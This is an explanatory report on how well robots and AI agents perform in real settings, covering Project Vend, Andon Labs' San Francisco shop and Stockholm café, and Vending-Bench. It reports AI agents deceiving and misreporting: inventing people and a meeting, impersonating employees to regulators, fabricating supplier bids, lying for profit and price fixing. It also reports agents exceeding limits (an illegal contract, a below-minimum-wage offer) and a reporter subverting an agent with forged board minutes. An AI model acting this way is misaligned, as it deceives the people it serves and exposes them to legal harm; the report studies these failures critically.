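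The kitchen videos also cover only a few objects and skills. They don't show whether the robot could wipe up juice from a leaking carton or keep working if someone moved the bin. Some of the work was slow, and the researchers sped up the clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer by 4 to 14 times. The simulated household competition included far more attempts, but without the friction and wear of a real kitchen.

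### Why field results can mislead

A working service is better evidence of usefulness than a video, but operators choose where to offer it. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that picks and stores goods, works in an area without people and calls for help with items it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes by itself, but only after an employee has moved it into position. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. That figure covers work that companies have found suitable for robots, and would probably be lower for a random sample of warehouse jobs.

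Human help can hide nearly all of a robot's failures from the customer. If a cleaning robot finishes 80% of its chores alone and a remote operator completes 95% of the rest, the customer sees 99% of the chores done. If the robot improves and finishes 95% alone, the customer sees 99.75%. The share of chores that need a person would fall from 20% to 5%, but the customer would notice little difference.

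A count of interventions would help, but it needs careful interpretation. During the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars requested confirmation of a decision they might well have made correctly without help. A company could reduce such requests by improving its software, accepting more risk or avoiding difficult streets. The most useful record would include every attempt, the conditions, the time taken and what each human helper did.

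Even that record doesn't show how large the gap is between single and combined tasks, because Waymo's crash rates come without matching success rates for perception, prediction and planning as separate tasks.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after a total of about 170 million miles, and the figure was still 82% after 271 million. The software may have stayed about as good, or it may have improved while the cars moved on to harder streets.

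## AI agents running shops and businesses

Running a small shop is a combined task that lasts for weeks. Most of the decisions, such as finding a supplier or setting a price, are easy on their own, but they all affect the same pool of cash. Suppose a drink costs the shop $2.00 and sells for $2.50. A 25% discount cuts the price to about $1.88, so the shop loses about 12 cents on every drink. To avoid this, an agent has to check a customer's discount request against the supplier's invoice, which may be weeks old.

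### Project Vend, phase one

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler, although Claudius didn't know this.

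Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and it refused requests for dangerous items.

Claudius still lost money. When employees asked for tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold many at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some items away. It kept charging $3.00 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that a neighboring fridge had it for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

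Some of these were failures to connect one decision with another. When an employee questioned giving staff 25% off although they made up 99% of customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Other mistakes had little to do with connecting decisions. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online for all six, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Anthropic didn't test the decisions separately, so the gap between single-task and combined-task performance can't be calculated.

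The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius claimed to have discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it emailed Anthropic's security team, then invented a meeting in which security had explained everything as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

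### Phase two

Anthropic blamed much of the loss on missing tools and on Claude's training to be helpful. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had yet made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One agent sold credits at its happy-hour price, which brought in cash immediately but amounted to a loan with "abysmal interest".

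Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that by December the office business was doing much better and rarely had a week with a loss. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced Sonnet 3.7. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. It also got two AI colleagues, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a merchandise designer called Clothius. The business expanded to New York and London.

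Because these changes overlapped, the profits can't be credited to any one of them. The table gives the likeliest explanation for each result.

| Result in phase two | Likeliest explanation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Prices usually covered costs | Procedures and tools: Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them | The models were also better |
| Discounts fell by about 80% | The chief executive agent and stricter prompts | Customers grew tired of asking for deals |
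| Much of the custom merchandise made a profit | A separate agent with its own design tools | Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made engraved cubes cheaper |
| The shop dropped an illegal contract | Human help: an employee told the agents about the law | None |

Anthropic considers the required checks among the most effective changes. It is less impressed with Seymour Cash, who approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment of customers. Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour and Claudius also sometimes spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things, just as repeated votes can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. Clothius was more useful, probably because it had a separate job.

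People still did the physical work and intervened when the agents made bad decisions. The illegal contract was an agreement to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, and announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive after a vote meant only to choose the agent's name. The profit figures don't show what these mistakes would have cost if nobody had intervened.

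Reporters at The Wall Street Journal took over a similar kiosk, with one agent, Claudius, running it and another acting as chief executive. According to Futurism, the business started with $1,000 and went bankrupt after the agents ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. One reporter had shown Claudius forged board minutes that suspended the chief executive's powers. Much the same arrangement could therefore stay profitable in one office and go bankrupt in another, depending on how hard the customers tried to cheat it.

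### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full-size shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff for the shop, Andon Market, which sells books, candles, games and prints. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and a faster, cheaper Google model for speech.

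The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the shop had lost $13,000 by late April. By September, about $62,000 of the $100,000 remained. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, a German report on roughly the shop's first four months, puts revenue at about $25,000 from 800 products and AI costs at about $26,000.

The AI bill alone was more than the shop took in, but cheaper AI would not have made it profitable. Fortune (2026) says that Luna hired two full-time workers. At $22 an hour, the lower of the two wages that The New York Times reported, two people working 40 hours a week would cost about $30,000 over 17 weeks. That is also more than the revenue, before paying for any stock or rent. (The reports don't make clear which of these costs came out of the $100,000.)

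Andon Market's basic problem was that it sold only about seven products a day. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna's pricing probably hurt sales. Luna charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25, and it originally told staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to ask for every price by telephone. The staff put prices on the goods anyway.

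Luna also lost track of an attendance policy it had written, while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, it gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and decide whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna could apply the policy once reminded to look for it, so its failure was in not connecting the policy to the lateness sooner.

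Staff at Andon Labs' shop appear to make some decisions themselves, although cofounder Lukas Petersson says the company's businesses have no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. Luna, the shop's AI manager, keeps track of deliveries and deals with suppliers, but shop assistant Felix Carson sometimes ignores its instructions to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna has also repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. Carson told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the shop alongside "an AI that has a checklist", but he also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility when staff needed time off.

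### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona read the lease, listed the urgent jobs, advertised for staff, interviewed candidates and hired two baristas. The café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The headline overstates the evidence, because revenue without costs doesn't show whether the café made money. Two deals brought in $1,269. One customer paid for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid to have a pastry named after it. If the revenue includes both deals, they supplied 27% of it.

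Mona made its worst mistakes in ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at 5 a.m., so a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also sent ten separate orders to another supplier within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees, and it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

Other orders didn't suit the café's kitchen. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona bought 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf where customers could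 see them.

These mistakes resemble those of the agents given several computer jobs at once, which also lost track of jobs they could do when given one at a time. But Mona's business had deadlines, perishable food and people affected by its decisions, and nobody could reset the café and try again.

### Simulated profits and real ones

Andon Labs had already built a simulated version of the task, Vending-Bench. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries can fail and customers may demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. The test is unusually long. Each run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 75 for typical SWE-bench Pro tasks, according to a slide in a talk listed by AI Engineer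 (2026).

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July, according to TechFeed. That is 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy would earn. The estimate comes from a calculation, not from a person playing the simulation.

Newer models don't always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models but behaved more honestly. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had deceived others to increase their balance. Andon Labs found no such cases with Opus 4.8, though the model still took part in price fixing. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that Opus 5 made up supplier bids. A simulated balance can therefore rise because a model is more willing to lie, but a real shop that lied might lose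 its suppliers or face legal action.

Competition also lowers profits. In one round of Vending-Bench Arena, where agents sell in the same place and can trade with one another, GPT-5.6 Sol won with $7,400, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, and Kimi K3 had $3,200. The order could easily change in another round.

So far, simulated profit has been a poor guide to real profit. Results did improve in both the simulation and the office shops, and Sonnet 4.5 did well in both. But by September 2026 the best models had been making thousands of simulated dollars for months, while Andon Market had lost about $38,000. The comparison is loose because Andon Market runs on a different model, sells different goods, and pays for a shop and staff. A fairer test would have one model run the same kind of machine in both settings, with the same starting money and tools.

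The simulation also leaves out some of the problems the real businesses had. Its score doesn't depend on whether a kitchen has a stove or an employee turns up on time, and its customers don't spend weeks inventing new tricks the way Anthropic's staff did.

### How much a few businesses can show

Individual cases are good evidence that a failure can happen and sometimes of how to fix it. Project Vend shows that an agent can sell below cost for weeks, and that making it check costs before it quotes a price can help. The reports can't show how common such failures are, because they mostly leave out the decisions that went well. For example, Mona's five missed deadlines would be a much worse record if it had placed ten orders with that wholesaler than if it had placed a hundred.

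Agents have also run too few businesses to estimate how often they would succeed. If three similar shops all failed to make a profit, the true share of profitable ones could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Shops run by people also often lose money in their first months, and Andon Labs didn't open a matching shop with a human manager and the same budget.

As with robots in service, more cases would help only if owners recorded every attempt, all the human help, and the quality of the results. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a system that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents. Those who sign up will probably be unusually keen on the idea, so even complete records of their results may not show how an agent would do in an ordinary company.
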